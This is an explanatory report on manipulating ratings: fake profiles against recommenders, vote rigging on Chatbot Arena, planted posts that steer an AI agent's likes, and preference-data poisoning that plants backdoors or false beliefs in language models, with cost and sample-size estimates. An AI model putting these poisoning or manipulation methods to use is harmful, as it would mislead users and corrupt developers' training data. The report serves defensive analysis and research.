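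Asking users again later can reveal ratings that depended on a misleading reply. A week after their conversations, the developer asks a random sample of users, including some who gave no rating, whether the answer was useful and what happened next. For a task with hidden steps, the question should include the facts the user couldn't see. Ratings may fall over a week for harmless reasons, so the developer should randomly assign users to different versions of the system and compare how much the ratings fall for each. If a new version gets higher ratings than the old one on the day but not a week later, the improvement probably wasn't real.

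Detecting changes in users' taste requires a longer comparison. The developer keeps a random group of users on the old version for several months while others use the new one, then asks both groups to rate the same replies or posts without revealing which version produced them. If users of the new version rate flattering replies higher than the comparison group does, the product has probably changed their standards. The developer should also invite people who stopped using the product, because if users who dislike flattery leave, average ratings for flattering replies can rise even when nobody's taste has changed.

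Neither check shows whether a change is bad. People may come to prefer short, accurate answers because a good assistant gave them many, and Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Later ratings can also still be wrong. If a chatbot persuades a man that a quarrel was entirely his sister's fault, he may be just as pleased with the advice a week later. For conversations like this, the sample should also go to readers who have no stake in the quarrel and haven't talked to the chatbot about it.

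## Estimating what it takes to manipulate a recommender or a ranking

The number of fake ratings needed to shift an item's average depends mostly on how many genuine ratings the item already has. Suppose an item has 10 genuine ratings that average 3.2 out of 5. If the seller adds 20 fake five-star ratings, the average rises to (32 + 100)/30 = 4.4. If the item had 100 genuine ratings with the same average, the 20 fakes would raise it only to (320 + 100)/120 = 3.5.

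To raise an average rating from *g* to *t*, a seller needs *n*(*t* − *g*)/(5 − *t*) five-star fakes, where *n* is the number of genuine ratings. Getting from 3.2 to 4.4 takes two fakes for every genuine rating, and getting from 3.2 to 4.8 takes eight. Pulling a good item down takes far fewer fakes. An item with 60 genuine ratings needs 60 five-star fakes to rise from 4.0 to 4.5, but only 10 one-star fakes to fall from 4.5 to 4.0.

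New and rarely rated items are therefore the easiest to manipulate, however many ratings the platform has in total. Honest ratings are also least reliable when there are few of them. In Nieman Lab's *How “engagement” makes you vulnerable to manipulation and misinformation on social media* (2021), the computer scientist Filippo Menczer describes his group's study of an algorithm that ranks items by a mix of quality and popularity. Relying on popularity usually lowered the overall quality of what the algorithm promoted, because the algorithm amplified early reactions from a few people, which are mostly noise. A few fake ratings can have the same effect, but the manipulator chooses whether they push an item up or down.

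### Fake profiles that resemble real users

Many recommenders don't use a plain average. A classic design finds people whose past ratings resemble a given user's and predicts that the user will like what they liked. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how invented users could mislead such a system. It predicted a user's rating of a film as

*r̄ᵤ* + Σ *wᵥ*(*rᵥ* − *r̄ᵥ*) / Σ *wᵥ*,

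where *r̄ᵤ* is the user's average rating, *rᵥ* is neighbour *v*'s rating of the film, *r̄ᵥ* is that neighbour's own average, and *wᵥ* is how similar the two people's tastes are. The sums run over at most 20 neighbours, who are the most similar people among those who have rated the film.

A fake profile has no influence unless it becomes one of those neighbours, so it needs a history of ratings that resembles a real person's. A profile that rates only the film being promoted has no other films in common with real users. The system also discounted similarities that rested on fewer than 50 shared films, then ignored any below 0.1. A correlation of 0.8 over five shared films would count as 0.8 × 5/50 = 0.08, so the system would ignore it.

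Suppose a recommender counts all neighbours equally, a viewer's average rating is 3.5, and her genuine neighbours all rated a film half a point below their own averages. The system predicts 3.0. Fake users who average 3.6 then give the film a 5. If they take five of the 20 neighbour places, the prediction rises to about 3.5. If they take 16, it rises to about 4.5. When only four genuine people have rated a film, fakes can take those 16 places without displacing anybody, so this kind of recommender is also weakest on rarely rated items.

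Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They chose 22 target films, from one with no ratings at all to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Some fakes rated the other films at random around the site's overall average. Better-informed fakes rated each film around that film's own average, which many sites publish. The researchers also tested a second type of recommender, which matches similar items instead of similar users. These are the results for the better-informed fakes:

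| Recommender and aim | Predicted rating, 25 fakes | Predicted rating, 100 fakes | Top-40 appearances, 25 fakes | Top-40 appearances, 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users, promote | +1.03 | +1.30 | +1,286% | +1,918% |
| Similar users, bury | −0.66 | −0.96 | −67% | −75% |
| Similar items, promote | +0.36 | +0.47 | +158% | +117% |
| Similar items, bury | −0.33 | −0.36 | −33% | −71% |

With the first recommender, users' top-40 lists originally contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 targets. After 100 fake accounts promoted the targets, the average rose to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. The fake accounts made up only 1.3% of all accounts, and the first 25 caused most of the increase.

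Promoting and burying are different tasks because people look only at the top of a list. Half of the recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. Someone promoting a film has to lift it above nearly all the others, and users won't see any difference if its predicted rating only rises from 2 to 3. Burying a film only requires pushing it below the point where users stop looking. But most films never rank above that point, so burying is useful only against those that already do, such as a competitor's bestseller.

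The recommender based on similar items was far more resistant. It predicts a person's rating from that same person's ratings of similar films, so a fake user can't insert a 5 into the calculation. Fake users can only change which films the system treats as similar, and their attempts sometimes backfired. When 100 of the less informed fake users tried to make the target films appear less often, the films appeared more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

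An operator could easily miss the attack. The recommender's average error across all films never rose by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, because an attack on 22 films hardly affects predictions for the other 3,382. The researchers made no effort to hide the fakes, which rated every film on the site.

### Newer attacks on newer recommenders

Later researchers replaced hand-written rules for fake profiles with neural networks that learn to generate them. One example is *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022), where "black-box" means that the attacker can't see how the recommender works. Huang (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, reports promising results with a single fake profile. The method treats users and items as linked points and designs the fake profile as a new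 point with well-chosen links. Many current recommenders also use other information about users and items, known as side features. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, extended a profile generator to imitate these features and reported strong results on benchmark data.

So a developer can't assume that a neural recommender is safe, or that an attack must involve many accounts. But in much of this literature, the attacker has the full table of who rated what. On a real site, an outsider would have to collect those ratings page by page, which takes time and may set off the site's defences. Success on a benchmark is therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how well an attack would work on a real site.

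There is less evidence of real attacks on recommenders than the literature sometimes implies. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* lists Sony, Amazon and eBay as companies that reported suffering from fake-profile attacks. In Lam and Riedl's account, however, Sony's film division admitted in 2001 to inventing critics' quotes to advertise its films, which involved no recommender. They do report that Amazon had found some abuse of its recommendations at least twice, and that eBay users bought good ratings from each other.

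### How one false vote attracts genuine ones

The estimates so far count each fake only once. A visible false rating can count for more, because people who see it may rate differently. This effect can't be measured from past votes, since a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore assigned the first vote at random.

Researchers spent five months manipulating the scores of comments on a news site that they have never been free to name. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Some started with one false upvote, some with one false downvote, and the rest with neither. A false upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it. It also raised the comment's final score by 25% on average and made the comment 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

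False downvotes hardly changed the final scores. They attracted some extra downvotes, but even more people upvoted to correct them. False upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

A false upvote could work by drawing attention to a comment or by changing what readers think of it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team separated these effects by following the same users over time. Manipulated comments attracted more upvotes and downvotes, but the researchers found little sign that a false upvote brought in a more generous set of voters. Similar people voted more favourably, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

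In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar test on Reddit, where scores also determine how prominently the site displays a post. Their software gave random posts one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and recorded the scores four days later, excluding its own vote.

| One false vote on Reddit | Effect on average final score | Effect on the chance of a score of 2,000 or more |
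|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.0% | +24.6% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.2% | little or none |
| Upvote on a comment | no clear effect | little or none |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% | −46.6% |

The two experiments had opposite results for comments. On the first site, false upvotes had a lasting effect and false downvotes did not, while on Reddit it was the reverse. The sites' designs may explain this. The first site listed comments by time, so a false vote changed the score people saw but not the comment's position. Reddit lists comments by score and shows only the top 200 by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that a single downvote pushed some comments out of sight before anyone could correct it. A developer estimating how far false votes will spread should therefore start with how the score affects visibility.

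The effect is also uneven, which the averages don't show. Most Reddit posts finish with a score of 2 or less, with or without a false vote, so the gain comes from a minority of posts that would have done fairly well anyway. If such a post would otherwise finish on 100, one false upvote attracts roughly 11 genuine ones. In separate tests of the 500 most active communities, the upvote had a significant effect in only 22%, although many of the 500 had too few posts for a reliable test.

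One vote can matter this much because so few people vote. An earlier report on the same posts, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote. If this rough estimate is right, one planted vote adds as much as 400 ordinary visitors do on average. According to the report, several false votes should have a larger effect than one, but the experiment did not test this.

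A misleading early lead in popularity doesn't always last. In the Music Lab experiments of 2006, thousands of people chose among 48 unknown songs in separate online "worlds". Seeing earlier download counts led people to make different songs the most popular in different worlds. Later analysis of the same data found that popularity moved closer to the songs' real appeal as more people chose. An item that people keep rating for months has time for this correction, but a news post usually stops getting attention within a day or two.

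### When the raters are language models

Language models now also rate and select content, and they may follow a crowd more readily than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 models. Each simulated listener saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. In one world, the listeners chose independently. In eight others, they saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in another eight, the most recommended songs were also at the top of the list. Each model simulated 12,960 listeners in total.

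Visible counts shifted every model away from its independent choices. The average shift, measured by KL divergence, was about nine times the human figure when the models saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Someone who controlled those 30 listeners could probably decide much of the outcome, although the experiment included no planted false recommendations.

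Models that reason before answering were much less susceptible. GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did with the ordered list, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were also less susceptible, so newer models may do better. The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the models read lyrics and gave recommendations.

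Other tests of herding in language models have found little or none. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), 12 simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about longer library hours. All of them upvoted it, whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that earlier reports of herding came from telling a model how many others had chosen each answer, which resembles a textbook psychology experiment. When the models had to learn each other's opinions through discussion, the herding shrank and sometimes vanished.

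These results are a good reason not to use simulated readers to estimate how people will react to a false vote. They are less reassuring about software that actually rates things, because a model browsing a feed or a shop sees an explicit count beside each item, and Hashemi and colleagues found the strongest effects under that condition.

### The Like Trap

An outsider may not need to submit false ratings if an AI agent does the rating. X offers tools that let agents manage accounts, and these agents can like posts for their owners. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) tested whether planted posts could change an agent's feed by influencing what it liked.

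The recommender in their simulation is a simplified version of the one in *OASIS* (2024), a simulator of social media populated by AI agents. A neural network turns each post and each user's profile into a list of numbers. The similarity of two such lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. A post's score is

*s* = sim(user, post) × (1 + average similarity of the post to the last five posts the user liked).

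The recommender finds the 100 posts with the highest scores and shows the agent ten of them at random.

An outsider can exploit the second factor. Suppose a genuine post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted post has a similarity of 0.70. Before the agent has liked anything, the genuine post scores higher. If the agent then likes five posts that have a similarity of 0.95 to the planted post and 0.60 to the genuine one, the planted post scores 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37, ahead of the genuine post's 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

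The planted posts form a chain to reach that point. Those in the first stage are close to the user's profile, so the recommender shows them without any help. Each later stage is a little further from the profile but close to the stage before, so likes for one stage raise the scores of the next. Under simplifying assumptions, the chain can reach a similarity as low as σ/(2 − σ²), where σ is the similarity of the genuine post that would only just make the top 100. If σ is 0.80, the limit is 0.59.

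Xing and colleagues ran the simulation for 50 user profiles, one at a time. Each agent browsed a pool of 2,000 genuine posts and 200 planted ones, 40 in each of five stages, for 400 rounds. The attacker knew the user's profile but not which model ran the agent, and added all the planted posts at the start. The table gives averages per user. Its third column shows how many planted posts became candidates even though their similarity to the profile was too low to put them in the top 100.

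| Model running the agent | First round in which last-stage posts filled half the feed | Planted posts that likes brought in | Likes for those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 209 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 |

All six models were similarly susceptible to the manipulation, and the largest GPT-5.4 model was not clearly safer than the smallest. The manipulation worked even on GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which liked the planted posts only about as often as genuine ones. A separate test with OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that people can run themselves, also ended with many planted posts in the feed.

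The second column can easily give too strong an impression, because it records the first time that last-stage posts took five of the ten places, not how long they stayed there. The feed is a random draw, so this will eventually happen by luck. If 20 of the 100 candidates were last-stage posts, a feed would contain two of them on average, but there would be a 2.5% chance of five or more in any one round and a 92% chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds.

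The simulation also favoured the attacker. Planted posts made up 9% of the pool, no new posts arrived, and the recommender removed every post that the agent had liked. The genuine posts closest to the profile therefore ran out, and some of the later planted posts may have moved up because they had less competition. Likes also had an effect, since the later stages appeared sooner when the formula gave likes more weight. But the chain was less important than the theory suggests. With only the last stage planted, 40 of the 50 users still saw posts from it, because likes for similar genuine posts had already raised the planted posts' scores.

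On a large platform, many more genuine posts would closely match any profile. If the last post to make the top 100 had a similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.80, the lower limit for planted posts would rise from 0.59 to 0.87, so the attacker could not lead the agent nearly as far. Real feeds also depend on other users' reactions and a post's age, which the researchers left out. The planted posts in the main experiment kept the subjects and claims of genuine ones, so the results show that likes can steer an agent's feed, but not that an agent would come to like something harmful or false.

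### Votes on chat models

Developers also compare chat models by public vote. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two models and votes for the better one. The site hides the models' names to prevent people from voting for a favourite. It then fits a score *Q* to each model, so that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is 1/(1 + e^(−(*Qᵢ* − *Qⱼ*)/*s*)), where *s* is a constant.

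*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this protection is weak. A simple classifier using only which words a reply contained could identify a chosen model with about 95% accuracy on suitable prompts. The researchers then simulated false votes on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.7 million real votes.

| Change in rank | False votes | Comparisons the attacker had to start |
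|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more comparisons than votes because the site picks the two models at random. With about 129 models, a given one appears in roughly one comparison in 65. The model in third place was hard to move because it had over 77,000 genuine votes, about four times as many as the models on either side of it. As with star ratings, manipulation gets harder as genuine votes accumulate, so a newly listed model is an easier target.

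Another study of the same votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), suggests that these numbers are too high for a cleverer attacker. It found that a few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The most efficient strategies included votes between two other models, which can change the target model's position because the site fits all the scores together.

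Against a site with no defences, the attack in the first study would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. This figure doesn't apply to the real site, which already had bot detection and limits on use. If the site counted only votes on new prompts, each attempt would cost about $2.20, and moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000 for 45,000 attempts. A company about to launch a model could afford that, though it is a lot to spend on a prank. When the study came out in January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

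### What fake engagement costs, and what the law forbids

The leaderboard study's cost formula also works for other kinds of false feedback. The total cost is ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *a* + *N* × *c* + *b*, where *N* is the number of false actions, *m* is how many one account can perform before the platform notices, *a* is the price of an account, *c* is the cost of each action, and *b* is the cost of preparation. For star ratings, *m* is usually 1, so the price of accounts matters most.

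Fake accounts are cheap. In December 2025, a University of Cambridge team published an index in the journal *Science* of what it costs to verify them. Passing the text-message check for a new account cost an average of $0.26 with an American phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. The 20 accounts in the example at the start would therefore cost about $5 with American numbers and nearly $100 with Japanese ones. The real cost is higher, since platforms delete many fake accounts and building a convincing history takes work. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the whole market, because platforms can count only the fakes they catch.

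Several governments have recently made this trade riskier. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews, including reviews by people who don't exist. It also bans buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot followers or views, if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake and used them to exaggerate their own importance for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A UK ban on fake reviews, in force since April 2025, also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

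These rules protect consumers from false impressions, so they cover some kinds of manipulation better than others. A shop that buys five-star ratings is clearly breaking them. Someone who buys likes to spread a political message may fall outside the American rule, because the purpose isn't commercial. A heart on a private chatbot reply is probably not a consumer review, since nobody else sees it, even if the developer later uses it to train a model. The site's terms may forbid such votes, but to enforce them the developer would first have to work out which users were sending the votes.

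## Estimating what it takes to change a language model through its ratings

A film recommender predicts ratings with a known type of formula, so an outsider can estimate how many fake profiles would change a prediction. Nobody has a comparable formula for a chat model. Training on one rating changes billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and those changes can affect answers to questions the rater never asked. Researchers therefore plant misleading ratings in a training set, train a model on that set and test how the model's answers change.

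The results depend on how much the attacker controls. Someone who writes training examples chooses the prompt, the reply and the rating. An annotator rates replies that a model wrote, and may also write the prompts. An ordinary user can only write prompts and give the replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Ordinary users are by far the largest group, but most of the early experiments gave the attacker more control than these users have.

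### Attackers who write or label the training data

Developers often train on public preference datasets, in which each entry has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack in which someone adds complete entries to such a dataset to make the model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a good or bad light. The researchers added 2,000 entries to a dataset of 44,000. A reward model trained without these entries preferred the planted type of reply to the one people had originally chosen 22% of the time, and adding them raised this to 88%. One round of training against the corrupted reward model then doubled the frequency of these mentions in most of the experiments.

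The attack also worked on a dataset of 349,000 entries with preferences taken from Reddit votes, where only 1% of the entries were planted. After the attack, the reward model preferred the planted type of reply 90% of the time, up from 65% before. Part of the apparent success therefore came from replies that the model would have preferred anyway.

An annotator has less control. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who wants to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word. The annotator wants the word to make the model comply with any harmful request, so they add it to harmful prompts and mark the more harmful of two replies as better.

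About 210 such labels, or 0.5% of the data, were enough to corrupt the reward model. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the chat model trained against it stayed safe until about 5% of the labels, more than 2,000, were poisoned. The annotator can't write the chat model's replies or rate them at this stage, because the reward model does the rating. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, worked at 3%. A corrupted reward model therefore doesn't always produce a corrupted chat model, and broad changes seem to need more poisoned data than narrow ones.

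### A user with only prompts and thumbs

Ratings can only reward what a model already says, and a model that has never heard of an animal won't normally describe it. *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues first posted in July 2025 and later revised, describes how an ordinary user can get around this limit. The user sets up a conversation in which the model may give either a true response or a false one, and rewards only the false one. Models usually complied with this setup. GPT-5 gave the false response in 43% of trials, and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B, in 47%.

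Rewarding a response can make it more common only if the model already gives it sometimes, but not always. Suppose the model gives the false response with probability *p*. The user can then reward it in a fraction *p* of attempts, and each reward can raise its probability by at most 1 − *p*. In a simple mathematical model, the effect per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%.

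The effect can carry over to ordinary questions because training that makes a statement about an animal more likely in one unusual conversation changes parameters that the model also uses in other conversations about that animal. Developers rely on this overlap when they train on a few thousand polite replies and get a model that is polite to everyone. They can't remove the overlap without making preference tuning useless.

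Hillel and colleagues built training sets that imitate the logs of a live service, rather than attacking a real one. Most sets had 2,000 rated examples, with 1,800 from a public dataset of ordinary preferences and 200 from the simulated attacker, who approved of false statements and disapproved of true ones. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and repeated the tests with Qwen. The main training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Williams and colleagues also used in their experiments with simulated users. After training, Hillel and colleagues asked the model ordinary questions without the special set-up.

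| Test | Planted ratings | Share of training set | How often the model gave the false or unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, two choices | 200 | 10% | 51% or 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news, two choices | 200 | 10% | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news, two choices | 100 | 1% | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code, free answers | 200 | 10% | 60% |
| False facts, free answers | 100 to 2,000 | 10% to 40% | no clear effect |
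| False facts, free answers | 5,000 | 50% | 16% |

In the first test, the model had to choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that said it was not. It chose the false statement 51% of the time after the basic attack, and 65% of the time if the rated conversations had also included the ordinary question. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the 51% may mean that the model had become unsure rather than that it had accepted the claim. This is still a large change, since the model had previously answered 95% of these questions correctly.

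Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%, compared with 63% before training. Learning a false claim about one animal changes the model very little overall, so a developer who checks only general scores will miss the change. For the same reason, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model probably won't prevent the change.

### Why free answers were harder to change

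People rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, such as what the animal is, the false facts mostly did not appear. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned, and in every case the model gave the answer it would have given before. The false facts appeared in 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and the researchers call this result preliminary. No attacker could expect to supply half of a large service's ratings.

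A model's choice between two given statements is easier to change than its answer to an open question, because the model only has to compare the two. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in 1,000, while the true alternative has a probability of one in 2,000. The model will now pick the false sentence when choosing between the two, but it will still say something else 999 times out of 1,000 when asked an open question.

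The special set-up also weakens the attack. In a separate test, the researchers wrote the training examples directly, without the two-way choice. With the same share of poisoned data, the model chose the false statements in 97% of two-choice questions and gave them in 93% of free answers. So the model could easily learn the false statements from 200 examples, but it had trouble applying what it had learned in a strange conversation to an ordinary one. A user who can only give a thumbs up or down therefore has much less power to change the model than someone who can edit the data.

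Insecure code was the exception. The simulated attacker rewarded code that skips a standard security check when it contacts a website, and this flaw then appeared in 60% of the model's free answers to coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does than to make it contradict what it knows. Skipping the check is a common shortcut in real code, so the model didn't have to learn anything new. The code result is more worrying for a developer than the invented animals, because a programmer may use the code without noticing the missing check.

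The training method also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the test on invented animals with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The false claims appeared in 11% of the two-choice questions and 5% of free answers. The paper describes these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The DPO result supports the claim that the weakness isn't unique to one method, but it doesn't show that all methods are equally exposed.

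The study also did not test a reward model that stands between the ratings and the chat model, as in Meta's experiment, or other rewards that favor different behavior. Commercial services may filter suspicious ratings before training, and Hillel and colleagues say they could not evaluate such safeguards. On this evidence, a few hundred dishonest ratings can change how a small model chooses between two given answers, and can make it repeat a bad habit it probably already had. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred ratings from ordinary users can make a chatbot state a new falsehood unprompted.

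### Whether the number or the share matters

The test with false financial news contradicts developers' common assumption that honest ratings dilute dishonest ones. Under that assumption, manipulating a service with a hundred times as many users would take a hundred times as many fake ratings. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model chose the false headline 47 percentage points more often than before. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the increase was 39 points. The poisoned share had fallen from 10% to about 1%, but the effect was only about a sixth smaller.

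Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model towards the same false claim. A clean example about a recipe or a cover letter pushes it in some unrelated direction, so clean examples do little to cancel the poisoned ones, however many are added.

A much larger experiment found the same pattern at other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training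 text. In later fine-tuning on example conversations, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many planted examples were needed.

This supports the idea that the number matters most, but Souly and colleagues studied a stronger attacker, one who can write the poisoned documents. They did not test training on ratings, or whether the behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

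Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned labels probably matters more than the number. They found that two passes over data with 3% poisoned labels were less effective than one pass over data with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and they never changed the size of the dataset, so this test can't really separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

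The theoretical argument for the share is stronger. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and co-authors that an attacker who adds preference pairs to a dataset must add a number proportional to the dataset's size. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.) Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. In a simplified version of DPO, each reversed label shifts the training gradient, which is the direction and strength of the data's push on the model, by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. To make training end at a chosen target, the reversed labels must cancel the whole push that the honest data would exert there. This takes at least ‖*g*‖/(2β) reversed labels, where ‖*g*‖ is the strength of that push and β is a training setting.

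The formula may also reconcile the two sets of results. The push *g* is a sum over all the honest examples. Each example that contradicts the target behaviour adds to it, so the more of these there are, the more labels the attacker needs. Examples about other subjects add almost nothing, so honest ratings probably dilute an attack only if they concern the same question.

Suppose an attacker plants 100 ratings for a false claim in a training set with 10,000 honest ones.

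| Honest ratings in total | Honest ratings on the same question | Planted share of ratings on that question |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

In the first two rows, hardly anyone else asks about the subject, so ten times as much honest data doesn't help. In the last two, 1% of honest ratings concern it, so a larger service is better protected. Obscure subjects are then the easiest to manipulate, as rarely rated films are in a recommender. Hillel and colleagues tested invented animals and false headlines against general-purpose clean data, which probably contained almost nothing on either. Their result may therefore be close to the best case for an attacker. Adding honest ratings on the same question would show how much of the effect remains.

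A developer also has to distinguish the ratings that people submit from those that end up in the training set. Meta's reward model for hearts learned from about 100,000 messages with a heart. If a service had collected a million hearts and its developer drew 100,000 at random, an attacker would have to plant about 1,000 to get 100 into training. With ten million hearts, it would take 10,000. Sampling therefore gives a busy service some protection, even if an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned examples in training. But at one minute per rating, 1,000 ratings take about 17 hours, which one person could manage without buying any accounts.

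### Hostile raters in deployed chatbots

Meta has published unusually detailed data on how people treat a chatbot that learns from them. The company opened BlenderBot 3 to US adults in August 2022. Each message had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and anyone who pressed thumbs-down could give a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude" (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Meta expected some of this feedback to be malicious and planned to filter the feedback by user before training on it.

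In the companion paper *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) estimated how much damage such users could do. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 messages labelled by about 20 simulated users. With honest labels, its error rate was 4%. When half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Trolls who labelled at random raised it to 16%. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. They raised the error rate to 21%, and none of the filters the researchers tried lowered it.

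These numbers describe a blunt attack on a very small training set, with about 40% of the labels wrong in the main case. They are of little use for estimating what a careful attacker with a single goal could do. The user in *LLM Hypnosis* resembles a gaslight troll more than an ordinary one, because he gives consistently false ratings on a subject where few honest users will contradict him, rather than spoiling ratings in general.

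The BlenderBot data give some idea of how common hostile users are. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. In a conversation of average length, two flagged messages were enough. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial by this definition.

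Paid workers with no stake in the conversations then judged a sample of the bot's messages. Their judgments make it possible to check whether people in adversarial conversations also gave dishonest feedback.

| Users' reaction to the bot's message | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 77% |
| Thumbs up | 92% | 81% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 44% | 50% |

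In both groups, messages with a thumbs-up were better than messages without feedback, and those marked inappropriate were much worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations seems to be genuine. But it was less reliable than in standard conversations, where a thumbs-up went with a gain of about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 in adversarial ones. People pressed thumbs-up on 1.5% of messages in adversarial conversations and 2.6% in standard ones.

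Hostile language doesn't reliably indicate that a user is trying to manipulate the model through ratings. A user who swears at a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly, and users who want to plant a false claim have good reason to stay polite. A developer therefore can't use the BlenderBot figures to estimate how many users are trying to change the model. The figures do suggest that discarding every rating from a rude conversation would waste a lot of honest feedback.

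Sincere approval can also push a model in a harmful direction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real log in which a user gets a chatbot past its safety rules and then responds positively to its answers. The user may have wanted only those answers and not meant to influence later versions of the model. A developer who trained on the log would still reward the harmful behaviour.

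None of these works, the latest from 2026, reports a confirmed case of outsiders changing a deployed language model through its ratings. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay deliberately taught it bad behaviour in 2016, but through the messages they sent it. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because chatbots make false statements for many reasons and a planted one would look like an ordinary mistake. Only the developer has the ratings needed to trace it, and the developer would also need a record of which ratings went into which version.

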